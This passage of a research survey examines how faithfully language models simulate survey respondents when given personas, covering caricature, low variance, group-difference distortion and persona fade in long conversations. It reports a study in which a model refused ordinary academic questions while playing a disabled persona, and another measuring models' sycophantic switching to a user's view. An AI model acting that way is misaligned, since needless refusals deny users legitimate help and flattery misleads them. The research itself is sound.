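The gender results may have a similar explanation. Men and women rate offensiveness almost identically, so comparing the model's ratings with theirs couldn't reveal a gender default even if the model had one. When a model has to invent a person, it usually has to specify a gender, and the two Llama models mostly made that person male. A question on which men and women differ widely would better test whether these models also default to men's opinions.

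## Checking simulated people against real people

Any mistake in how a model plays a persona also affects the persona shift. Let D be the share of default answers that agree with a statement, P the share that agree when the model plays a member of some group, and H the share of real people in that group who agree. Then

D − P = (D − H) − (P − H)

A persona study reports D − P, the gap between the model's default answers and its answers as the persona. The real gap between the default and the group is D − H, and the persona's error is P − H. Suppose a model supports a carbon tax in 55% of its default answers and 20% of its answers as a farmer, while 40% of real farmers support one. The study would report a gap of 35 percentage points, but the real gap is 15 points. The other 20 points come from caricature, which means portraying a group as more extreme or more uniform than it is.

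An error in the other direction makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the model produced the simulated farmer's answers by slightly adjusting its default ones, the farmer might support the tax 50% of the time. The apparent gap would then be 0.05, a third of the real one.

This subtraction works for averages but not for the Wasserstein distance, which has no direction. The real distance between the default and the group is at least the difference between the measured distance and the persona's error, and at most their sum. With a measured distance of 0.35 and an error of 0.20, the real distance could be from 0.15 to 0.55.

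A researcher who knows H can compare it with D directly, without using a persona. But surveys have covered only a small fraction of the questions researchers might ask a model, so it would be useful to know when simulated people can stand in for real ones. The error P − H is also worth studying in itself because it shows what the model gets wrong about a group.

### The case for simulated respondents

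Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that a language model doesn't have a single bias. It has learned the views of many groups from their writing, and a description of a person can bring out the matching views. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and proposed four criteria for it:

- Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
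- Readers can work out the person's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the background given in the prompt.
- The relationships between people's backgrounds, opinions and behaviour match those in human data.

A caricature could meet the second criterion more easily than a faithful simulation, because an exaggerated conservative is easier to recognise than a typical one. The exaggeration would reliably show up only under the fourth criterion, which requires comparison with survey data.

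For their main test, Argyle and colleagues turned respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, into short first-person backstories. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person voted for president. They compared its predictions with the reported votes using the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous leaning underlies each two-way choice. The correlation was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. GPT-3's training text predated the 2020 election, so it couldn't have memorised that result.

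These correlations are high, but the backstories included the person's party, and most partisans vote for their own party's candidate. A rule that all partisans vote this way would also have done well. GPT-3 did much worse on people who leaned towards neither party, to whom that rule doesn't apply.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model far more information in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then gave a model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey (GSS), a broad survey of American attitudes, as that person. The simulated answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The model's match rate was therefore about 85% of the participants' own. With only demographic details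 in the prompt, this ratio was about 71%.

The interviews made the simulations more faithful, but they also left less for the model to fill in. A persona built from a transcript is therefore good for predicting what someone thinks but poor for finding out what the model assumes about people like them. A bare label such as "a farmer" reveals those assumptions better.

Giving a model more data about a person doesn't always improve its simulation of them. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) cites evidence that simulations of specific real people, or "digital twins", respond much the same whether the model receives hundreds of the person's survey answers or only their demographics. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modelled.

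### Answers that vary too little

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies surveys from 2016 and 2020. Each persona rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The personas' average ratings were close to the real respondents' averages, but ratings varied much less between personas than between real people.

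The relationships between ratings and personal traits were also unreliable. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the simulated and the real data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so a researcher using the simulated data would have concluded that a trait made people warmer towards a group when it made them colder, or the reverse. Small changes in wording also altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

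In the invented death penalty example, a model that always answers "disagree" almost matches the Democrats' average (2.0 versus 2.1). Its Wasserstein distance from their answers is still 0.23, because many Democrats chose one of the other three options.

Low variation also inflates any gap measured in standard deviations. If real ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, a gap of 5 degrees between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the same gap is 0.5 standard deviations. The simulated groups would look much further apart than the real ones, even though their averages were correct.

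### Caricature and the view from outside

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure caricature in free text. The name refers to the four parts of a simulation: context, model, persona and topic. The method compares a text written as a given persona on a given topic with two reference texts, one on the same topic by an unspecified person and one by the same persona with no topic specified.

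The first step tests whether a classifier can tell the persona's text from the unspecified person's. If it can't, the persona has made no detectable difference, so the text doesn't count as a caricature. The second step tests whether the text is more about the persona than about the topic. It finds the words that best distinguish the two reference texts, uses them to define a direction in the space of meanings, and measures how far the text lies towards the persona's end. An essay on cooking by a simulated Black woman would score high if it were mostly about being a Black woman.

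Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 caricatured political and marginalised groups the most, especially on general, uncontroversial topics. A specific topic gives the model something to write about besides the persona's identity. However, the method uses no human writing, so a high caricature score could mean that the model exaggerates or that members of the group really do bring up their identity. The scores also depend on how the model writes as an unspecified person, which is close to its default voice.

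In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared answers from four language models with answers written by 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others, from outside the group, answered as they imagined a member would. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did.

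They trace both problems to training. People rarely state their race or gender when they write online, so text that contains "a blind person" is often about blind people rather than by them. A model trained on such text learns to associate the label with what others say about the group. Training also rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours a group's most common answers. Using names associated with a group instead of labels reduced the first problem, and more random sampling reduced the second, but neither problem disappeared entirely. Lutz and colleagues also found that using names reduces stereotyped wording.

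### Combinations of answers that nobody gives

A simulation could match the real distribution of answers on every question and still contain no realistic people. Suppose half of a population answers yes to all of ten questions and the other half answers no to all of them. A program that flips a coin for each answer will match the 50–50 split on every question, but only about one in 500 of its simulated people will give the same answer to all ten, as every real person does.

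Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure that detects this problem. It treats each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and finds the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one. To prevent a few unusual people from dominating the result, it uses the 95th percentile of these distances, then divides it by the same figure for distances between real people:

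respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → other real)

A value of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on the 2024 ANES and on American respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of social and political values. They generated 100 people for each combination of demographic traits and compared the models with simple statistical methods.

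| Source of the simulated people | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores every connection between a person's opinions. The statistical methods had a big advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same real people they were meant to match. Their results therefore show what is possible with human data, and the comparison with the models isn't a fair competition. Generating more people didn't eliminate the gap. With 10,000 simulated people for each combination, separate draws reached 1.00 on the WVS, while the three models tested at that size scored 1.09–1.13.

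Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and a small version of Gemini simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, and missed unusual ones. On the ANES, the other three models simulated many people who were unlike anyone in the human sample.

This matters for work on worldviews because a worldview is a combination of opinions. A simulated farmer may be as likely as real farmers to oppose a carbon tax and as likely to support farm subsidies, yet hold a combination of views that no real farmer holds. A default voice that seems close to farmers on each question may therefore be far from every individual farmer.

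### Pew's digital twins

In a large 2026 test described by Wang, Shan and Ku, the Pew Research Center gave a language model each survey panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew then compared the simulated panelists with the real ones, including by race, age and party.

Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

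Pew's work depends on interviewing people, so it has a stake in whether simulated people can match real ones. But in its test, the model's errors still followed group lines even though the model received each person's own earlier answers as well as a label.

In their own experiment, Wang, Shan and Ku measured such errors using 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from an older Pew survey on economic inequality, plus 1,513 Americans from an international survey on national identity. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters received eight of each person's earlier answers and predicted others. For a typical question, 22–51% of a model's answers would have to change to match the real distribution. For a simple regression trained on other people's answers to the same question, the figure was about 2%. Adding 15 demographic details improved the typical model by less than one point.

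Unlike Pew, they found that the models made groups look too similar. Among real respondents, White people were 20 points more likely than Black people to say that the federal government shouldn't prioritise reducing economic inequality. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. Where real groups differed by at least 5 points, the typical model's difference was about a fifth as large.

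### Exaggerated and flattened groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models exaggerated differences between groups, similar to what Pew found. The researchers gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a person's demographic details and asked for that person's answers to 10 GSS questions or 16 WVS questions. For Sonnet, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Across all four models, the typical gap was 1.3 to 4.7 times the real one.

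They also measured η², the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but about 67% among the people one model simulated. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10% of the variation among real people and 60–69% among the models' simulated people.

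η² rises when groups are further apart, but also when people within each group answer more alike. Suppose two equally large groups have averages 0.2 apart. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, group membership explains about 1% of the variation. If it is 0.1, membership explains 50%. The low variation that Bisbee and colleagues found could therefore produce a large η² by itself. The inflated gaps are better evidence that the models also exaggerate how far apart the groups are.

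Small samples also call for caution because they inflate η². Even if a trait has nothing to do with the answers, η² averages (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k groups and n people. Chen and colleagues simulated about 100 people per question, so seven political categories would give a value of about 0.06 by chance. The median excess over the real value in the GSS tests was 0.026–0.104, so chance could account for a good part of it unless the analysis corrected for this bias. The gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups is also too large on average. Neither bias is large enough to explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

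A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer in that person's group can exaggerate some differences between groups and flatten others. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy, all the simulated Democrats will support it and all the simulated Republicans will oppose it, so a 15-point gap becomes 100 points. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support it, everyone in the simulation will support it, and the 20-point gap disappears. Real models aren't this rigid, but the effect would fit Pew's report of both exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers.

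If that were the full explanation, asking a model for the probability of each answer should reduce the exaggeration. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the excess in η² for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.136 to 0.054 on the WVS and from 0.051 to 0.031 on the GSS. For Sonnet, it hardly changed on the WVS and rose from 0.081 to 0.104 on the GSS. At least some models appear to overestimate how far apart the groups are.

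*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

| Study | Information about each person | Simulated group differences | Comparison with a simple method |
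|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (Pew) | Demographics and earlier answers | Tended to be too large | Not applicable |
| Wang, Shan and Ku | Demographics and eight earlier answers | About a fifth of the real size | Worse than a regression |
| Chen and colleagues | Demographics | 1.3–4.7 times too large | No better than a demographic lookup |
| Ratto | Demographics | Too small or too large, by topic | Worse than the survey average |

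A researcher can't correct for caricature by shrinking every persona shift by the same factor, because some of the shifts are already too small.

### Which groups models simulate worst

Ratto found that accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that it fell for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for silicon sampling, whose supporters hoped it would help with groups that are hard to survey. Kennedy, Shor and Austin also found that reordering the facts in the prompt could move overall estimates by ten points or more, so some errors that look like beliefs about a group may come from the order of those facts.

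In Wang, Shan and Ku's data, the models did worst on differences by religion and ethnic origin. Real Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' simulated answers, atheists were more likely to say so. Almost half of the differences by ethnic origin that the models produced were in the wrong direction.

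With a full profile, the typical model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Income limits how much people can save, but people with the same income can disagree about why some people are poor. Persona studies of worldviews are mostly about attitudes, where the simulated groups are least reliable.

Evidence is mixed on which party's supporters AI simulates less accurately. The Pew Research Center singled out Republicans, and its separate summary of earlier research concludes that AI has more trouble representing Republican views than Democratic ones. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports larger errors for Democrats (13.8 points) than for Republicans (11.7) or independents (10.4). Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, found that its simulation pulled every group's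 results towards an even split.

### When simulation works

Models estimate the overall distribution of answers best when a researcher asks for it directly. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On the GSS, the divergence was 0.056–0.090 when the models gave one answer per person and 0.011–0.023 when they gave probabilities. Weighting the simulated people to match the real population barely changed these results, so they don't depend on how the researchers chose their sample.

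Predicting individuals is harder. Chen and colleagues mainly compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the GSS, the table was right 58.9% of the time, the best model only tied it, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the WVS, the table was right 38.8% of the time and no model did better than 28%. Ratto used an even simpler baseline, which gave every group the survey's average answer, and the models' answers for specific groups were still less accurate.

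Simulated polls match real ones much more closely on familiar questions. Verasight's simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using 5,000 simulated people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight tested forecasts for 14 races and found that simulated polls had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

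Kumagae and Kaneko found some conditions under which models beat the method of drawing each answer separately. Their main tests included up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt. Including all the earlier answers improved every model on both surveys, and it put Gemma 4 12B significantly ahead of separate draws on the WVS and Llama 3.3 70B ahead on the ANES. Two more capable models that weren't in the main test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also slightly ahead on the ANES. All six original models beat separate draws after their simulated answers were adjusted to match the real distribution for each question, but this adjustment requires the human answers that the simulation is supposed to replace. No model under any condition beat the method that also accounts for how pairs of answers go together.

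Simulated people may be better suited to experiments than to polls. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that hadn't been published and so couldn't have been in the training text.

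An experiment compares two conditions, so errors common to both cancel out. If a simulated group's support for a tax is 20 points too low both before and after the group reads an argument, the estimated effect of the argument will still be right. The persona's error doesn't cancel out in a persona shift, because it affects only one side of the comparison.

### What a persona's errors reveal about the model

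If a simulated farmer opposes a carbon tax more than real farmers do, the extra opposition comes from the model or the prompt. Persona answers can therefore be good evidence of how the model portrays a group even when they are poor evidence about the group itself. The portrayal may not reflect everything the model has learned, since a model can contain accurate information about a group's views and still misrepresent them when it answers as a member.

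Wang, Shan and Ku tested how much of the portrayal comes from the demographic label by giving each model one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile. The typical model reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the Pew data when they grouped its predictions by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when they grouped them by the characteristics of the people who had given the earlier answers.

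Stock ownership shows the effect. Among real people, those earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000–50,000. Simulated people with these incomes in their prompts differed by 51 points. When the researchers regrouped the same predictions by people's actual incomes, the difference was 2 points. The model mostly answered as a typical high or middle earner, whatever the person's earlier answers suggested.

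The errors might also indicate whose viewpoint the model reflects. For example, a model that portrays Republicans inaccurately and Democrats accurately might reflect a Democrat's view of politics. Some of the evidence fits this interpretation. Models tend to be less accurate for poorer and less educated people, and several of the default voices in the previous section were closest to college graduates. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that models often describe groups the way outsiders do.

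A model can be more accurate for some groups than for others without having a viewpoint. Suppose 50% of the public agrees with a statement, along with 55% of college graduates and 30% of people without a high school diploma. A model that gives every group the public average will be off by 5 points for graduates and 20 points for people without a diploma, because the second group is further from the average. To show that a model has a viewpoint, a researcher would have to show that its errors exceed these baseline errors by more for people without a diploma than for graduates.

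Showing that a simulated person sounds like an outsider doesn't identify the model's default worldview either, because every outsider belongs to some other group. If a model describes women as men imagine them and men as women imagine them, neither group's view is its default. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's explanation predicts this kind of result, since text that names any given group is often about its members rather than by them.

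A viewpoint should also produce consistent errors. Ratto found that different models distort groups differently, and sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily between models and between topics, a pattern they call "machine bias". Differences between models could mean that each has its own viewpoint, but arbitrary changes between topics are hard to reconcile with any stable viewpoint.

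A better test would compare the simulated group with what real people believe about that group. Suppose 40% of Republicans support a policy, but Democrats guess that 20% do and Republicans guess 38%. If 20% of a model's simulated Republicans support the policy, the model matches the Democrats' mistaken guess. If it also portrays Democrats as Democrats see themselves, and both patterns hold across many questions, that would be good evidence of a Democratic viewpoint. If it instead portrays Democrats as Republicans see them, it is probably repeating what each side writes about the other.

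Researchers can also test whether the errors point towards the model's own default. If a persona blends the default with the real group's views, as in the earlier example of the Democrat persona, and w is the default's share, then

P − H = w(D − H)

Plotting the persona's error against the real gap for many questions gives a line with slope w. A positive slope means that the model shifts the persona's answers toward its own default opinions, and a negative slope means that it shifts them away, as it did with the farmers who opposed the carbon tax. Sampling error in H would produce a positive slope by itself, because H is on both sides of the equation. A researcher could avoid this by splitting the real respondents at random and using one half for each side.

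This test needs default answers, persona answers and human answers to the same questions, and few studies collect all three. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) comes close, since it describes an empty persona alongside personas built from full profiles, summaries and demographics. If the slope were positive for every group a model played, the errors would all lean towards the model's default opinions.

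## Testing whether a persona changes more than surface wording

A model can answer a survey as a conservative without changing in any other way. It can do this by picking the options that its training text associates with the group named in the prompt. A persona with a deeper effect would also change the model's responses to questions the researcher hadn't tried, its open-ended answers, and its work on tasks that don't ask for opinions, and the effect would last through a long conversation.

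The same doubt applies to a model's default answers. If assistant training gives a model a character in roughly the way a persona prompt does, the left-leaning answers in earlier sections could be little more than a habit in how the model answers surveys. Five tests help to separate imitation from a deeper change, and researchers can also run most of them on a model with no assigned persona.

### New questions and new wording

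If a persona's effect follows a regular pattern, a researcher should be able to measure it on some questions and predict it on others, and the pattern should hold when the prompt is reworded. A model that passed this test would be using a general idea of the person, while one that failed might only be reacting to a phrase. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*

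They defined a persona effect as a change in log odds. If a model picks option A over option B with probability p, the log odds of A are ln(p / (1 − p)). The effect is the difference between two personas that differ in a single attribute:

effect = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Suppose a persona who is comfortable with risk picks a gamble 80% of the time, and one who avoids risk picks it 40% of the time. The log odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is about 1.8. Log odds have no ceiling, unlike the percentages in the asker experiments. The measure also compares two personas directly, so an unusual baseline can't distort it.

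Zhou and colleagues varied 57 attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits. They used seven open models with 7–9 billion parameters, each before and after assistant training. For each model, they looked for a rule that would turn the attributes' effects before training into the effects after it. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A richer rule uses a separate multiplier, or gain, for each combination of attribute and task, 171 in all. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

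The single multiplier removed about 62–79% of the squared error that would result from predicting no persona effect. Separate gains removed up to 3.1 percentage points more, a significant improvement for two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Much of a persona's effect on a finished assistant is therefore a stronger or weaker version of its effect on the base model. Training didn't affect all attributes alike, though. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task.

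Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable". Gains that work on new questions for one model don't carry over to another. When the researchers used gains from a different pair and adjusted only the overall strength, the predictions were worse than the single multiplier's in 40 of 42 cases.

Rewording the prompt caused similar problems within a model. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of handling this in six of the pairs. Reuse keeps the old gains and adjusts only their overall strength, while refitting estimates every gain again from answers to the new prompt. Refitting predicted unseen questions better in all six pairs. It helps when rewording changes the gains relative to one another, because a single adjustment can't make one attribute's gain larger and another's smaller. However, refitting usually needed 16–32 questions per attribute to overtake reuse.

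Two sets of gains can be almost identical and still fail this test. Suppose three attributes have gains of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 under one wording and 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 under another. All six numbers are close to 2, so the correlation is above 0.99 if the averages aren't subtracted first. After subtracting them it is −1, because the attribute with the largest gain under one wording has the smallest under the other. In the real data, the correlation was 0.97–0.99 without subtracting the averages and only 0.15–0.63 after subtracting them.

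The old gains were often still useful when the prompt had new examples or the persona moved between five countries. But in base models, a trait inside a full personal profile had only 2–10% of the effect it had alone. A researcher who measures the effect of "conservative" as a bare label therefore can't assume that it has the same effect in a page-long biography.

These were small models choosing between two options. Larger models are steadier, but rewording still affects their answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models with up to 685 billion parameters and shuffled the questions 250 times. The model's earlier answers stayed in the context, so shuffling also changed what came before each question. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings of the same statement had a standard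 deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, although the models always chose their most probable answer. Paraphrasing the statements significantly increased the variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. If a persona appears to shift the rating of one statement by a few tenths of a point, the shift could easily come from the order of the questions.

### Free text against multiple choice

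A model assigned a persona might choose a questionnaire option that it would never argue for in writing. If the same views appear in both formats, the list of options can't have produced them.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports an early version of this test on seven models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each persona combined a demographic label with a stance from Pew surveys, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. The models were asked to write statements that this person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters. Steerability was the share of statements that supported the assigned stance.

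They called a persona incongruous if people in its group are less likely than others to hold its stance. People who fit such personas aren't unusual. By their count, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

| Topic | Stance with no label | Label that fits the stance | Label that conflicts with it |
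|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Models were on average 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards unusual combinations of group and stance than towards typical ones, and the gap was largest in politics. Adding a label that fit the stance had almost no effect on steerability compared with giving the stance alone, while adding a conflicting political label lowered it by nearly 16 points. When the models failed to express the assigned stance, they sometimes wrote the view that people stereotypically expect of the group.

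A model may fail to follow a persona for reasons other than a conflict with its own views, so the failure doesn't necessarily reveal its default worldview. Suppose a model playing a liberal who favours military spending keeps writing statements against it. An observer might conclude that the model itself opposes military spending, when the word "liberal" caused the failure.

Liu, Diab and Fried also tested the argument directly by giving each model the original Pew questions as multiple choice, with no persona. They then checked whether the model was more steerable towards the stance it had chosen. It was 51.5% of the time, barely above chance. How strongly a model favoured a stance by default explained only 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018, a correlation of about 0.13). On this evidence, a researcher can't work out a model's survey answers from the personas it resists.

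Default views could still influence what models write, despite this result. The models usually wrote what the prompt asked for, so there was often little resistance to explain. GPT-3.5 scored 98–100% on most kinds of persona, and with 50 statements per persona, one or two statements could decide which of two opposing stances scored higher. The default answers also came from multiple-choice questions, and Röttger and colleagues found that such answers can differ from what a model writes. A fairer test would compare a model's resistance with the side it takes in an essay when the prompt doesn't assign one.

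Llama models trained with human feedback were more steerable than those trained only on example replies, especially towards stances associated with liberals and women. This fits the idea that defaults matter, if the feedback training also gave the models a default in that direction. However, the two sets of models differed in training data as well as training method.

High steerability could also be a sign of shallow imitation. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model but wrote the least varied statements, scoring 0.19 on a measure of how much they differed in meaning, compared with 0.35–0.54 for the other models. It may have satisfied the prompt by repeating a stock argument for each stance.

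### Effects beyond opinion

A persona changes more than the opinions people associate with a group if it also changes how well a model solves chemistry problems. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2024) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law, medicine and ethics. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to answer as "a human" made no significant difference to its accuracy, so that persona served as a control. The model's accuracy was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, when it answered as a physically disabled person than when it answered as an able-bodied one. Refusals to answer made up 58% of its errors as a disabled person, and in these the model cited limits that it wrongly attributed to disabled people.

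Physical disability doesn't make people worse at chemistry, so the drop must come from how the model portrays them. One prompt told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, and the other two gave similar instructions, so the model may have treated a wrong answer as an accurate portrayal. But the assumption that a physically disabled person would be less able must have come from the model, because the prompt gave only the persona's label.

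*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* seems to contradict this. In that study, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assigned four newer models personas defined by sex, ethnicity or migrant status, then gave them 1,800 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were significant, fewer than the roughly 36 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. Only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

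The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the first study's large effects came from personas that the second didn't test. The table shows how many of the 24 question sets produced a significant drop for ChatGPT-3.5 compared with the "human" persona.

| Persona | Question sets with a significant drop |
|---|---|
| Physically disabled | 23 |
| Religious | 21 |
| Atheist | 20 |
| Trump supporter | 12 |
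| African | 4 |
| Hispanic | 2 |
| Asian | 1 |
| Caucasian, man or woman | 0 |

Gupta and colleagues also found few effects for sex and ethnicity. The two studies also used different prompts. Sorokovikova and colleagues used a plain sentence such as "You are a Hispanic person" and allowed only a single letter in reply, so the model could not refuse. Newer models may also be less prone to the problem. In Gupta and colleagues' study, 80% of personas had a significant drop in accuracy on at least one question set with ChatGPT-3.5, compared with 42% with GPT-4-Turbo.

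Salary advice produced much larger differences. Sorokovikova and colleagues had the models suggest an opening figure for pay negotiations in Denver, 30 times for each combination of person, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between people applying for the same job, 111 showed significant differences. Where the figures differed, the models tended to suggest less for women than for men, and less for refugees than for expatriates. When the researchers combined several traits, a male Asian expatriate got significantly higher figures than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 tests.

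The model played the woman or the refugee in the MMLU test, but the user was the woman or the refugee in the salary test, so the two results don't show that personas affect advice but not knowledge. The salary test measured the effect of asker cues. Asker cues can also matter on factual questions. In another experiment, models marked a user's answers to MMLU questions, and wherever the user's sex made a significant difference, they accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of who has the identity, a researcher could also ask a model playing a woman what salary she would request.

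Salary advice would be a good way to study default assumptions, because the question can also be asked without describing the applicant. Comparing the salary the model suggests in that case with the salaries it suggests for each kind of applicant would show which kind it treats most like an unspecified one. A multiple-choice opinion survey can't reveal this.

Personality research allows a more direct comparison between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 assistant-trained models two standard questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by having the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Another measured sycophancy by having the model answer a moral dilemma, then checking whether it switched sides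 when shown the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. The largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance, reached 82% across all the links.

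Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable and tested which measures could be used to detect the persona. Depending on the prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 37 to 81. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the models' questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on how they played the card game.

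The study's design may explain part of the contrast. The researchers built the personas from trait keywords, and the questionnaires cover the same traits, so a model can pass by recognising near-synonyms, while the card game doesn't mention self-control. An agreeable person also won't necessarily give in on a moral dilemma, so behaviour that agreeable people show more reliably would be a better test. But the study still shows that a questionnaire alone is poor evidence that a persona, or the assistant character, has the trait it reports.

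The personas in *Bias Runs Deep* changed models' behaviour a great deal, so a persona can change more than how a model describes itself. A persona may affect a task mainly when the training text links the two, as it often links religion with doubts about science. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that the deeper effects still reflect stereotypes.

### Long conversations and different tasks

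A persona prompt stays in place for a whole conversation, so a persona that governs a model's behaviour should last as long. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models played fictional characters such as HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They answered interview questions for the character in some conversations and ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe, in others. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added the same test questions at each.

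The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user made ordinary requests. Personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, an automated search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the persona's replies from the default ones. Models with a persona refused unsafe requests less often at first, but their refusal rate rose towards the default. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it. All the conversations fitted easily within the amount of text the models can process, so the persona prompt was always part of the input.

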